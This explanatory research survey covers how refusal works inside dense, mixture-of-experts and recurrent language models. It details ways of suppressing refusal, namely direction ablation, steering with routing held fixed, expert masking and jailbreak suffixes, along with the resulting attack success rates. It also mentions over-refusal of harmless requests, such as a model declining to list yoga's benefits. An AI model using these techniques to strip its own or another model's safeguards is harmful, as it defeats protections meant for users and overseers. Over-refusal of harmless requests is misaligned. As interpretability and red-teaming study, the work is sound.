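# Refusal mechanisms in mixture-of-experts and non-transformer language models

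## What is known about refusal in dense transformers, and what do other architectures change?

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests. A model asked for a defamatory article about a politician, for example, usually apologises and offers to help with something else. The model first learns to predict text, and its developer then trains it further on conversations, either by giving it sample answers to imitate, including refusals of harmful requests, or by rewarding the responses that raters prefer. This training adjusts billions of numerical weights and does not add an explicit rule for refusing, so researchers have to study the network to find out how it produces refusals.

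Researchers have so far studied refusal mostly in dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token (a word or piece of a word). The best-known result is that an experimenter can turn refusal off or on by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, along a single direction. Researchers call this steering, and it changes the model's behaviour as it runs, without retraining. Many of the models that people now download have a different design, and the result may not hold for them.

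### The residual stream

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers: 1,536 of them in the smallest Qwen 2.5 model discussed below, 5,120 in the largest. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, and this running total is the residual stream. For the token at position $i$ in layer $l$:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

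Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP, a feed-forward network, processes each token separately. Because the residual stream is a sum, a late layer can use what an early layer added, and an experimenter can add or remove a vector.

### Finding a refusal direction and testing it

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the residual stream just after the instruction, where the model is about to answer. They averaged each set and subtracted:

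$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

This difference in means gives one vector for each combination of layer and token position after the instruction. The researchers tested all of these vectors on 64 further prompts and kept the one that controlled refusal best while disturbing other behaviour least.

A refusal direction has to pass two tests. Adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it should make the model answer harmful ones. With $\hat{r}$ as the same vector scaled to length one, the two operations are:

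$$\text{adding: } x' = x + r \qquad\qquad \text{removing: } x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top}x)$$

Arditi and colleagues added the vector at one layer and removed it at all of them, in both cases at every token.

Suppose the residual stream held two numbers instead of thousands. Two harmful prompts give the activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), which average (5, 6). Two harmless ones give (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). The difference in means is $r$ = (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8). An activation's score, which measures how far it points along this direction, is the sum of its entries multiplied by the matching entries of $\hat{r}$. The harmful activation (4, 5) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and the harmless (3, 1) scores 2.6. Adding $r$ to the harmless activation gives (6, 5), which scores 7.6, close to the harmful average of 7.8. Removing the direction from (4,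 5) means subtracting 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.84, 5.12), which leaves (0.16, −0.12), with a score of zero.

Removal goes further than it needs to, since the harmless prompts average 2.8 along this direction, not zero. Some later experiments subtract $r$ instead, which would turn (4, 5) into (1, 1), with a score of 1.4. Subtraction and removal can therefore give different results on the same model.

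Both tests succeeded in all 13 chat models that Arditi and colleagues tried, which came from five families and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made the models answer harmful instructions that they had almost always refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The researchers also edited the weights to remove the direction permanently and checked what else had changed. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, the scores of the largest model in each family changed by at most 1.4 points. The same models' scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about misconceptions and conspiracy theories, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions are close to topics that models refuse.

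Arditi and colleagues called their work "more of an existence proof" than a study of how best to extract the direction, and they left open what the direction means. It might represent refusal itself, or it might represent "harm" or "danger", which then leads to refusal.

### How researchers measure refusal

Papers on refusal often report the refusal rate, which is the share of prompts that the model declines, and the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful prompts that it answers. A judge, now usually another language model, decides which prompts count as answered. The two rates don't always add up to 100% on harmful prompts, because steering can also make a model produce gibberish. If a steered model refuses 20 of 100 harmful prompts, answers 60 and produces gibberish for 20, its refusal rate is 20% and its ASR is 60%, or 80% if the judge counts every non-refusal as a success.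 For this reason, *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) gave its judge a separate "non-response" label. The judge's labels agreed with those of six human raters on 85% of a sample of 750 outputs.

Older work often detected refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) compared that method with human labels on 50 responses from a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Phrase matching found only 36% of the refusals, while a dedicated safety classifier found 84%. The sample is small, but a gap that size can hide the effect of an intervention. The attack success rate (ASR) can also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's message. When Arditi and colleagues tested the edited weights on a second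 benchmark, Llama-2 7B had an ASR of 22.6% with its default system prompt and 79.9% without one, while Qwen 7B changed little (79.2% and 74.8%). ASRs from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

Unlike steering, a probe reads a model's activations without changing them. It is a simple classifier trained on those activations, for example to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Its usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. If the harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.6 and the harmless ones 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A high AUROC means that the information is present in the activations, but only an intervention can show whether the model's refusals depend on it.

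### One direction, or several

The two tests show that one direction is enough to control refusal, but they do not rule out other directions, and later work has found some.

Instead of averaging activations, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step until it passed both tests and left answers to harmless prompts alone. They then looked for whole regions of such vectors. A cone of dimension $N$ consists of all the combinations

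$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0,$$

where the $b_i$ are at right angles to each other and every combination has to control refusal. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. As the dimension grew, more of the sampled directions worked badly, and this happened sooner in the smaller Qwen models.

Five perpendicular vectors could still all act on the same mechanism. When the team removed one of two perpendicular directions, the model expressed the other less strongly in later layers, because the layers in between are not linear. The team therefore set a stricter condition called representational independence, under which removing either direction must leave the other's expression unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this condition. In Gemma 2 2B, the ASR rose steadily as more of them were removed at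 once, and removing four or more gave a higher ASR than removing the difference-in-means direction.

This is good evidence for more than one mechanism, although an optimiser that searches for vectors that work may find ones the model never uses on its own. Wollschläger and colleagues checked one of their directions by optimising text to append to harmful prompts. The text could suppress the direction and get answers 36% of the time, so inputs can at least influence that direction. But they trained all their directions towards the same target responses, which they had generated with the help of the difference-in-means direction, and they acknowledge that shared targets may limit how distinct the mechanisms are.

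Models may also refuse for different reasons, such as a request being dangerous, being incomplete, or requiring a physical body. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 such categories. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions had cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet in all three models tested, adding almost any of these directions increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, until the model refused nearly everything. The wording of the refusals varied, with some directions producing moral objections and others a curt statement of confusion.

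Removing the directions revealed much larger differences between them than adding them did. On a pooled test set, removing a single-category direction turned fewer than a quarter of refusals into answers in 27 of the 33 combinations of model and direction. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 70% to 87% of refusals into answers. Joad and colleagues explain this with a core of internal features common to all the categories plus a tail of specialised ones. Adding a vector is therefore the easier test to pass, and a study that reports only successful additions has shown less than it may seem to.

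Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, report results closer to the original single-direction claim, at least for refusals that come from safety training. They increased the number of directions from one to five in two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, and gained almost nothing after the first. Three extraction methods each found directions that worked, which fits the idea of a cone of refusal directions. When a prompt instructed the model to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission, even five directions did not reliably control refusal.

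Recognising harm may also be separate from refusing. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. A jailbreak, a prompt or intervention that gets round refusal, could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. In reasoning models, the chain of thought also affects whether the model refuses. Yang and colleagues steered a dense 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on 100 harmful prompts, all of which it normally refused. Steering reversed 39% of the refusals when the original chain of thought was held fixed, 70% when there was no chain of thought, and 94% when the model wrote a new one under steering. This result comes from one model, but it suggests that anyone who steers a reasoning model and looks only at the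 final answer may miss the chain of thought's role in refusal.

"Refusal is one direction" is a fair summary of how easily an experimenter can control safety refusals in dense chat models, but it is too simple as a description of the mechanism. Finding several refusal directions in a model with another architecture would therefore not distinguish it from a dense model.

### What a mixture-of-experts layer does

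A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model keeps attention and replaces the MLP with many parallel feed-forward networks, the experts. A small network called the router scores every expert for the token at hand and passes the token only to the $k$ highest. In the form that Marbut and colleagues give, with $W$ for the router's weights and $x$ for the token's residual stream:

$$s = Wx, \qquad p_e = \frac{\exp(s_e)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}, \qquad y = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p_e\,\text{FFN}_e(x)$$

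The middle step, the softmax, turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. The layer then adds the weighted sum $y$ to the residual stream. Some designs also have a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of which experts the router selects.

This example has four experts with $k$ = 2 and uses the same refusal direction as the earlier one, (0.6, 0.8). The numbers are invented, and for simplicity each expert gives the same output for both tokens.

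| Expert | Output | Score, harmless token | Weight | Score, harmful token | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.644 | 2 | 0.644 |
| 2 | (4, −3) | 1 | 0.237 | −1 | 0.032 |
| 3 | not computed | 0 | 0.087 | 0 | 0.087 |
| 4 | (3, 4) | −1 | 0.032 | 1 | 0.237 |

For the harmless token the router picks experts 1 and 2, and the layer adds 0.644 × (1, 0) + 0.237 × (4, −3) = (1.59, −0.71). Along the refusal direction that comes to 0.39. For the harmful token it picks experts 1 and 4, the layer adds (1.36, 0.95), and the contribution to refusal is 1.57, four times as much. (Some models rescale the selected weights so that they sum to one, here to 0.73 and 0.27.)

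Findings about refusal in dense models may not transfer to mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. A dense model processes harmful and harmless prompts with the same parameters, whereas an MoE model may use different ones, so refusal could depend on a few "safety experts" or on the router itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes another complication. Changing the activations at one MoE layer can alter which experts the later layers select, so an experimenter cannot easily tell whether the changed activations or the changed routing produced the result. The number of possible routes is also very large. Choosing two experts out of eight allows 28 combinations in each layer, and choosing eight out of 256 allows about 400 trillion.

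A mixture-of-experts model could still have a refusal direction in its residual stream, just as a dense model does. All the experts write into the same stream, and later layers read the sum without any record of which expert supplied what.

The answer matters because MoE is now a common design. Marbut and colleagues count most leading models as MoE, both open and proprietary, though outsiders often have little evidence about the proprietary ones. Among open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), Mixtral, OLMoE, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and recent models from DeepSeek and Qwen all use experts. Barez and colleagues report 8 experts per layer in Mixtral, 256 in a 2025 DeepSeek model, and more in a 2026 DeepSeek release.

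### Models that carry a running state

MoE models change the feed-forward half of the transformer layer, while state-space and recurrent models change the mixer, the half that moves information between tokens.

In a transformer, the mixer is attention. It compares each new token with every earlier one and copies over a weighted blend of their contents, so the model has to keep a record of every token, and that record grows with the text. A recurrent model keeps a single state of fixed size, which each token updates. That state is all the model retains from earlier tokens, so it can't recover information that an update overwrites.

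Mamba, a state-space model, uses the current token to determine how much of its state to keep. RWKV derives its recurrence from a simplified, linear form of attention. Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with some attention layers; Zamba2, for instance, adds a few attention blocks to a stack of Mamba layers. Hybrids seem to be less common than MoE models among open-weight releases, but large developers make them. IBM's Granite 4.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, both from autumn 2025, are hybrids, and both come in versions with MoE layers, so a single model can differ from a dense transformer in having both recurrent layers and MoE layers.

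Mamba and RWKV layers also add their output to a residual stream, so a researcher can compute a difference in means and run both tests without changing the formulas. It is less clear what would produce a refusal direction in these models. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues traced the direction to attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. The eight heads that contributed most to it normally attended to the harmful instruction. When the researchers appended a string optimised to defeat refusal, those heads attended to the string instead and the refusal direction weakened. They examined only one model and one string, but a pure Mamba model has no attention heads to retrieve the instruction, so any information about the request that it uses when answering must be held in its state.

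Steering may depend less on attention than this suggests. Attention determines both which tokens a model reads from and what it copies from them. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced a refusal vector through three dense models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and found that it acts mainly on what attention copies and on the MLPs. When they froze every attention score at its unsteered value, so that the vector could not change which tokens the model read from, steering lost only 8.83% of its effect. Recurrent layers also copy content forward, so the result is encouraging for transfer, but only mildly, because the copying in these experiments still went through attention. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted steering vectors to Mamba and RWKV "with varying success", and they consider how to trace a cause through a long series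 of state updates an open question.

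## Do mixture-of-experts models have a refusal direction?

Subtracting a single difference-in-means vector suppresses refusal in at least some mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, much as it does in dense ones. Marbut and colleagues, in a paper first titled *Expert-Aware Refusal Steering*, tried this on three open-weight models and got answers to between 66% and 94% of harmful prompts. It is harder to establish how much of the direction comes from the experts. A second group, working on two of the same models, found that ordinary steering hardly worked unless the routing stayed fixed.

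### Steering the whole layer

The three models split their feed-forward layers into different numbers of experts. Mixtral 8x7B has 8 large experts per layer and uses 2 for each token, GPT-OSS 20B has 32 and uses 4, and OLMoE has 64 small ones and uses 8. Each model was given 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, under three conditions: no system prompt, a two-sentence instruction to refuse harmful requests, and the longer safety prompt written for Llama 2.

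Marbut and colleagues followed the method of Arditi and colleagues, including its way of choosing among candidate vectors, but subtracted the vector at one layer instead of removing the direction at all layers. The best vector always came from the last token of the prompt, at layer 15 of 24 in GPT-OSS, layer 17 of 32 in Mixtral and layer 8 of 16 in OLMoE. Changing the system prompt never changed the token or layer it came from.

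Steering raised the ASR, averaged over the system prompts, from 0% to 81% in GPT-OSS and from 20% to 82% in Mixtral. OLMoE reached 92%, but it already answered half of the harmful prompts without steering, so its result is weaker evidence.

The GPT-OSS figure comes from a reasoning model that was made to skip its chain of thought, because the researchers' selection method looks for refusal words at the very start of the output. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, left the reasoning on. They computed a direction from prompts the model consistently refused and prompts it consistently answered, then removed it at every layer and token. GPT-OSS answered more harmful prompts as a result, but the method was less reliable than in models without reasoning, and scores on ordinary reasoning benchmarks typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value. Three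 dense reasoning models in the study showed the same general pattern, so the experts probably did not make steering harder.

The chain of thought is a more likely reason. When Yamaguchi and colleagues fixed GPT-OSS's reasoning on a prompt and sampled several answers, the answers almost always agreed on whether to refuse. Their compliance scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, had an average standard deviation of 0.003, compared with 0.045 when the model reasoned afresh for each answer. An intervention on GPT-OSS in normal use therefore has to change what the model writes while reasoning, which the experiment without reasoning could not test.

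A refusal direction should cause refusal when added, as well as suppress it when removed. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, ran something close to the first test on Sarvam-30B, an MoE reasoning model for English and several Indian languages. They used harmful Indian-language prompts that the model had answered, and added the harmful-minus-harmless vector at layer 10 for each token it generated. The model then refused 65% of them (confidence interval 50% to 78%). A random vector of the same length produced refusals about 13% of the time, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just its size.

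With the vector added, the model refused only 4% of harmless prompts. In dense models, by contrast, adding the vector caused refusals of harmless requests too. At this strength, the vector seems to amplify an existing signal of harm. Adding the vector repeatedly also mattered. When the researchers added it in a single forward pass, the refusal word became more likely at layer 10, but the gain had disappeared by the last layer.

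### Separating the experts from the rest of the stream

The whole-layer vector includes the output of attention and of all the earlier layers, as well as that of the layer's own experts. Write $\Delta$ for a block's average output on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. The vector at layer $\ell$ is then

$$v_\ell = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \left(\Delta\text{Attn}_j + \Delta\text{MoE}_j\right).$$

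Every prompt ends with the same formatting token, so its starting representation cancels out. At layer 15 of GPT-OSS, the sum has about thirty terms, only one of which comes from that layer's experts.

Marbut and colleagues isolated this one term and split it further by expert. An expert that the router rarely selects gives too few outputs to average, so they forced the router to select each expert in turn, raising its score until its weight was close to one. This produced an output from every expert for every token, and a difference in means $v_e$ for each expert. They then steered in two ways:

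$$\text{one expert: } c\,p_e\,v_e \qquad\qquad \text{all selected experts: } c\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p_e\,v_e$$

Here $p_e$ is the router's weight for the expert on the current token, and $c$ is a strength chosen from ten values between 1 and 300. A weight of 0.2 and a $c$ of 50 multiply the measured difference by ten. The one-expert version acts on every token in proportion to $p_e$, even when the router has not selected that expert.

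The researchers tested each version in a fixed condition, using the layer and token position that had worked best for the whole-layer vector, and in a free condition, searching across layers. For the one-expert version, the free search covered only experts that the router selected at clearly different rates for harmful and harmless prompts, though those rates predicted steering success poorly. The table gives the ASR for each method, averaged over the three system prompts.

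| Model | Unsteered | Whole layer | One expert, free | All experts, free | One expert, fixed | All experts, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0% | 81% | 58% | 55% | 38% | 57% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20% | 82% | 60% | 68% | 18% | 32% |
| OLMoE | 50% | 92% | 85% | 78% | 90% | 71% |

Marbut and colleagues define "recovery" as the ASR of an expert-level method divided by the ASR of whole-layer steering. Averaged over all nine combinations of model and system prompt, recovery was 78% for both the one-expert and all-expert versions when the location was free. At the fixed location, it was 54% for one expert and 61% for all experts.

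A vector taken from a single expert can therefore reproduce much of the whole-layer vector's effect. Several experts may write similar information into the residual stream, and any of them could then supply a usable direction, so this result doesn't show that refusal is located in one expert. Combining two of the best single-expert vectors in GPT-OSS lowered the ASR to 5% or less, although the researchers suspect that simply adding two independently chosen vectors was a poor way to combine them.

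### What "recovery" leaves out

Recovery does not subtract the prompts that a model answers without any steering. For OLMoE with no system prompt, whole-layer steering had an ASR of 0.90 and steering with all experts at the fixed location had 0.79, which gives a recovery of 88%. But the unsteered model already had an ASR of 0.64. An intervention that did nothing at all would score 0.64 / 0.90, or 71%. The share of the gain is much smaller:

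$$\frac{0.79 - 0.64}{0.90 - 0.64} \approx 58\%$$

The problem is even clearer in Mixtral. Steering one expert at the fixed location gave an average ASR of 18%, slightly below the 20% without steering, yet the ratio of one-expert ASR to whole-layer ASR is still 22%. GPT-OSS is unaffected because it refused everything before steering.

After the same correction is applied to every entry in the table, the averages across the three models are 73% (one expert) and 71% (all experts) at a free location, and 46% (one expert) and 47% (all experts) at the fixed one. The experts' contribution looks smaller after the correction, particularly at the fixed location, but the ordering does not change, and a single expert's vector can still be effective.

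A second problem is that the ASR counts both refusals and non-responses as failures. One-expert steering at the fixed location in GPT-OSS left only 3% refusals, but 59% of the outputs were non-responses, many of them fragments of reasoning about the request. The method suppressed refusal but often failed to produce a usable answer. In Mixtral, steering with all experts at the fixed location left 68% refusals and practically no non-responses, so there the vector failed to suppress refusal. These two failures need different explanations, but a recovery figure doesn't distinguish them.

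The judge was also least reliable at telling answers from non-responses. Of the 408 outputs in the validation sample that it counted as answers, human raters agreed on 338 and called most of the other 70 non-responses. Small differences between the expert-level methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another. The strength setting adds more uncertainty, since the ASR did not rise steadily with $c$, and a value outside the list of ten might have worked better.

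### Does the remainder come from attention?

The whole-layer vector contains the output of attention, but the expert-level vectors do not. Marbut and colleagues conclude from the gap at the fixed location that attention probably plays a substantial role in refusal. The inference is reasonable, but the experiment compares one layer's experts with the whole stream, which also contains the output of earlier experts, as the sum above shows.

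The free search's choices suggest that earlier layers matter. When the researchers steered with all experts, the search never chose a layer later than the whole-layer site and usually chose an earlier one: layers 10 to 13 in GPT-OSS instead of 15, and layers 4 to 12 in Mixtral instead of 17. An earlier change passes through more attention and expert layers, which can build on it. Some of the free search's advantage may also come from having more candidate locations, and the fixed site was selected to suit a different vector.

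Recovery also doesn't measure how much of the refusal signal comes from the experts. The researchers could multiply an expert's vector by up to 300, so a small contribution in the right direction might steer the model as well as a large one. Measuring each block's contribution at its original size requires a different method.

Kompella and Mahajan used two such methods on Sarvam-30B, which has 128 experts per layer plus a shared expert. One method estimates how much each block's output directly raises the score of a refusal word. The other multiplies each block's output by the score's sensitivity to it, so it includes effects that pass through later layers. By the second method, the experts in the last layer had a total effect of +9.5 towards refusal, while attention in the same layer had an effect of −8.9. The first method gave the same signs for that layer, but also gave a large negative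 value to the experts one layer earlier.

An intervention supports the finding about attention. Halving the output of attention in the last layer made Sarvam-30B refuse 54% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, but only 1 of 35 harmless ones. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 9%. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated MoE model, the sensitivity-based method found a similar pair, with experts near the end of the network at +10.2 and attention a few layers earlier at −10.2.

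Weakening attention in the last layer of Sarvam-30B increased refusals. It should have reduced them if attention were simply the part of the refusal mechanism that expert-level steering misses. The two results can still both be right, because they concern different stages of the network. In the middle layers, attention has to bring information about the request to the last prompt token, and Arditi and colleagues found attention heads doing this in a dense model. Near the output, the experts may produce the refusal while attention counteracts it. Attention therefore explains what expert-level steering misses in the middle layers at best, and no one has yet measured both stages in the same model.

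### Learned refusal and refusal on instruction

System prompts widened the gap between whole-layer and expert-level steering. With no system prompt, GPT-OSS had an attack success rate (ASR) of 94% under whole-layer steering and 65% with one expert steered at the fixed location. With the longer safety prompt, these rates fell to 83% and 13%. Mixtral's rates with the same prompt were 77% and 1%. The prompt had little effect on OLMoE, whose rates were 93% and 88%.

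Marbut and colleagues propose that there are two kinds of refusal. One comes from safety training, which teaches a model to refuse certain requests by default, and the experts can express much of it. The other comes from an instruction to refuse in the system prompt, which precedes the user's message. Only attention can carry that instruction forward to the answer, because the experts process each token separately. The whole-layer vector includes what attention has brought in, so it keeps most of its effect when a system prompt is present.

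The pattern in GPT-OSS and Mixtral fits this account, and instructed refusals were also hard to steer in the dense models that Wang and colleagues tested. But attention also carries the harmful request to the last token, with or without a system prompt, so the two kinds of refusal can't differ only in whether they use attention. If they are distinct, the difference must be in how much the later experts add after the information arrives.

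Searching for a better place to steer reduced the effect of the system prompt but didn't remove it. In GPT-OSS, when the search could choose the layer, steering with all experts had an attack success rate between 51% and 59% in every condition. Steering with one expert varied more, falling from 73% with no system prompt to 28% with the longer system prompt. A direct test would block attention to the system prompt, leave the user's request visible, and check whether expert-level steering recovers.

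### When steering changes the routing

Steering an MoE model can also change its routing, and Barez and colleagues warn that the effect of the new routing is then hard to tell apart from the direct effect of steering. The router's scores are $Rh$, where $R$ holds its weights and $h$ is its input, so adding a vector $u$ to $h$ changes the scores by $Ru$. If the change is large enough, the token goes to different experts.

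*RARE* (router-agnostic representation engineering; Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects by removing the part of the steering vector that changes the router's scores. Suppose the stream holds three numbers and the router sends each token to whichever of two experts has the higher score. Expert A's score is the first number and expert B's is the second, so a token at (2, 1, 0) goes to A. Adding the steering vector (−2, 0, 3) gives (0, 1, 3), which goes to B. Setting the vector's first two entries to zero leaves (0, 0, 3), and adding that instead gives (2, 1, 3). The scores are still 2 and 1, so the token stays with A, but A and all later layers receive the change in the third number.

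In a real model the router's directions do not line up with single entries, so the method uses a projection. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions the router reads, then

$$h' = h + (I - QQ^\top)\,u, \qquad R(h' - h) = 0.$$

Mixtral's router scores 8 experts, so its output depends on at most 8 directions in the 4,096-dimensional residual stream. Excluding those directions removes little of the space.

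This protects routing only at the layer where the vector is added. Attention and the experts then transform the change, and part of it can affect the scores of later routers. Zhang and colleagues therefore run the model once without steering and save each router's input. During the steered run, they compare the new input with the saved one at selected layers and keep only the part of the difference that leaves the router's scores the same as in the unsteered run.

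On Mixtral, the correction worked as intended. Without it, steering changed the pattern of router scores, and the change grew with depth, from a cosine distance of 0.04 at layer 17 to 0.12 at layer 27, where 0 means no change. With the correction, the distance was below 0.00001 at most of the later layers and never above 0.004. These distances do not measure how often a token went to a different expert.

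Steering was also far more effective when the researchers kept the routing fixed, holding expert selection at its unsteered values. On Mixtral, this raised the average attack success rate of four steering methods designed for dense models from 9.5% to 51.8%. Across six MoE models, including GPT-OSS and versions of DeepSeek and Qwen3, the average rate was 8.9% without steering, 14.6% with the team's best vector, and 53.3% with the same vector and fixed routing. Fixing the routing raised the rate in all six models, by 20 to 64 percentage points.

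The gain came with a drop in accuracy on a 228-question sample of MMLU, from 77.8% to 67.8% on average, a far larger change than Arditi and colleagues saw in dense models. The gain also depended on the choice of vector. The best vector was a difference in means adjusted for how activations vary within the harmful and harmless sets. A plain difference in means had an average ASR of only 21.5% even with fixed routing, and in GPT-OSS its ASR was 6.5%, the same as with no steering.

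Zhang and colleagues also tested whether refusing requires different experts. They gave three models the same harmful request followed by either a refusal or a compliant answer, and compared the eight experts that each layer used most. In GPT-OSS, the refusal and the compliant answer shared 7.92 of the eight experts on average, while refusals of two different requests shared 5.34. The gap was similar in DeepSeek but narrower in Qwen3, at 7.18 against 6.71. Routing thus depended more on the topic of the request than on whether the response was a refusal, though the paper does not rule out that a few experts are tied to refusal.

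### Why the two papers disagree

Both papers steered Mixtral and GPT-OSS. Marbut and colleagues reached ASRs of 66% or more using an ordinary difference in means, without protecting the routing. Zhang and colleagues report that unprotected steering barely works on the same two models, where their best vector reached an ASR of 19.5% on Mixtral and 9.5% on GPT-OSS. The papers used different judges and partly different prompts, but those differences probably don't explain such a large gap.

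The interventions differed more. The successful whole-layer method subtracts a vector at one layer, and the researchers picked that layer by testing its effect on refusal. Zhang and colleagues add vectors at 20 of Mixtral's 32 layers and 20 of GPT-OSS's 24, and pick those layers by how far apart the harmful and harmless averages are. Adding vectors at 20 layers makes the routing more likely to drift. The strength of the added vectors may also matter, since Zhang and colleagues seem to have tuned it with the protection on and reused that value for the unprotected comparison. For GPT-OSS, another difference is that Marbut's team forced the model to skip its reasoning.

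Most likely, heavy steering at many layers risks routing drift, and a well-chosen vector at a single layer mostly avoids it. Neither paper tests this directly. A direct test would require recording which experts the router selects while a single-layer vector suppresses refusal, then repeating the run with the selections fixed to those made without steering.

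## How concentrated is refusal in a few experts?

A vector taken from one expert can suppress refusal, but that doesn't show that the model needs this expert in order to refuse. Masking tests this more directly. An experimenter prevents chosen experts from contributing to the output and counts the refusals that remain. Three studies of mixture-of-experts (MoE) models found that disabling a selected part of the model reduces refusal, but they differ widely on how large that part has to be. In one study, masking 12 of a model's 6,144 experts removed about a quarter of its refusals. In another, researchers had to mask almost half of a different model's experts before it answered most harmful prompts.

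### Choosing experts by how often the model uses them

Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEx*, began with three sets of prompts. The first held harmful requests from public benchmarks. The second held the same requests rewritten with jailbreak techniques, such as paraphrasing them or placing them in a different context, and the third held harmless requests. For each set $X$, the researchers measured how often the router selected each expert $e$:

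$$p(e \mid X) = \frac{\text{tokens in } X \text{ that the router sends to } e}{\text{all tokens in } X}$$

An expert that processes 300 of 1,000 tokens has a frequency of 0.3. The count includes both the tokens the model reads and those it writes.

How often an expert is used in one batch of prompts depends partly on which prompts the batch contains. The researchers therefore drew several samples from each set, listed the most-used experts in each sample, and kept only the experts that appeared on every list. They adapted this step from stability selection, a statistical method for choosing variables that stay important when the data change.

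Call the experts that survive this step $H$ for the plain harmful prompts and $J$ for the jailbroken ones. Two set operations then define two groups:

$$\text{detection group} = H \cap J, \qquad \text{control group} = H \setminus J$$

A jailbroken version of a harmful request keeps the harmful content, but the model is more likely to answer it. Experts that the model uses heavily for both versions might therefore detect harm. Experts that it uses heavily only for the plain version, which it usually refuses, might control the response.

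The table shows an invented layer with six experts, A to F, and lists the three most-used experts in each of three samples.

| Prompts | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | On every list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A, B, C | A, B, D | A, B, C | A, B |
| Jailbroken | A, D, E | A, E, F | A, D, E | A, E |
| Harmless | A, B, F | A, B, C | A, B, F | A, B |

Here $H$ = {A, B} and $J$ = {A, E}, so A goes into the detection group and B into the control group. With only the first sample, C would also have gone into the control group, but the stability step removes it because it is missing from the second harmful sample.

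The bottom row of the table shows a weakness in the method. A and B are also the most-used experts for harmless prompts, so A might be an expert the model uses for everything, and B one it uses for plainly worded questions. The method doesn't use the harmless set to define either group, and Lai and colleagues report that real models used their experts in similar ways for harmless and plain harmful prompts. The control group could also contain experts that help word a refusal after the refusal is already determined, since the count includes the model's own output.

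### Testing the two groups

Lai and colleagues trained a probe on the output of each expert in the detection group and each of five experts picked at random from nearby positions. The probes on the detection group consistently did better. The outputs of these experts therefore contain information about harm, but the result is weaker evidence that the experts specialise in detecting it. The team did not match the random experts for how often the router selects them, and an expert that processes more of a prompt may have a more informative average output for that reason alone.

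The table gives the refusal rate on plain harmful prompts before and after the researchers masked the whole control group.

| Model | Experts masked | Routed experts in all layers | Refusal before | Refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 5 | 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 | 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 | 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

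The 22% fall in Qwen3's refusal rate given in the paper's abstract is in percentage points. This is a loss of 23.5% of the original refusals, so about three quarters remained. Jailbreak prompts alone, with every expert active, lowered Qwen3's refusal rate to 45.2%, more than twice as large a drop.

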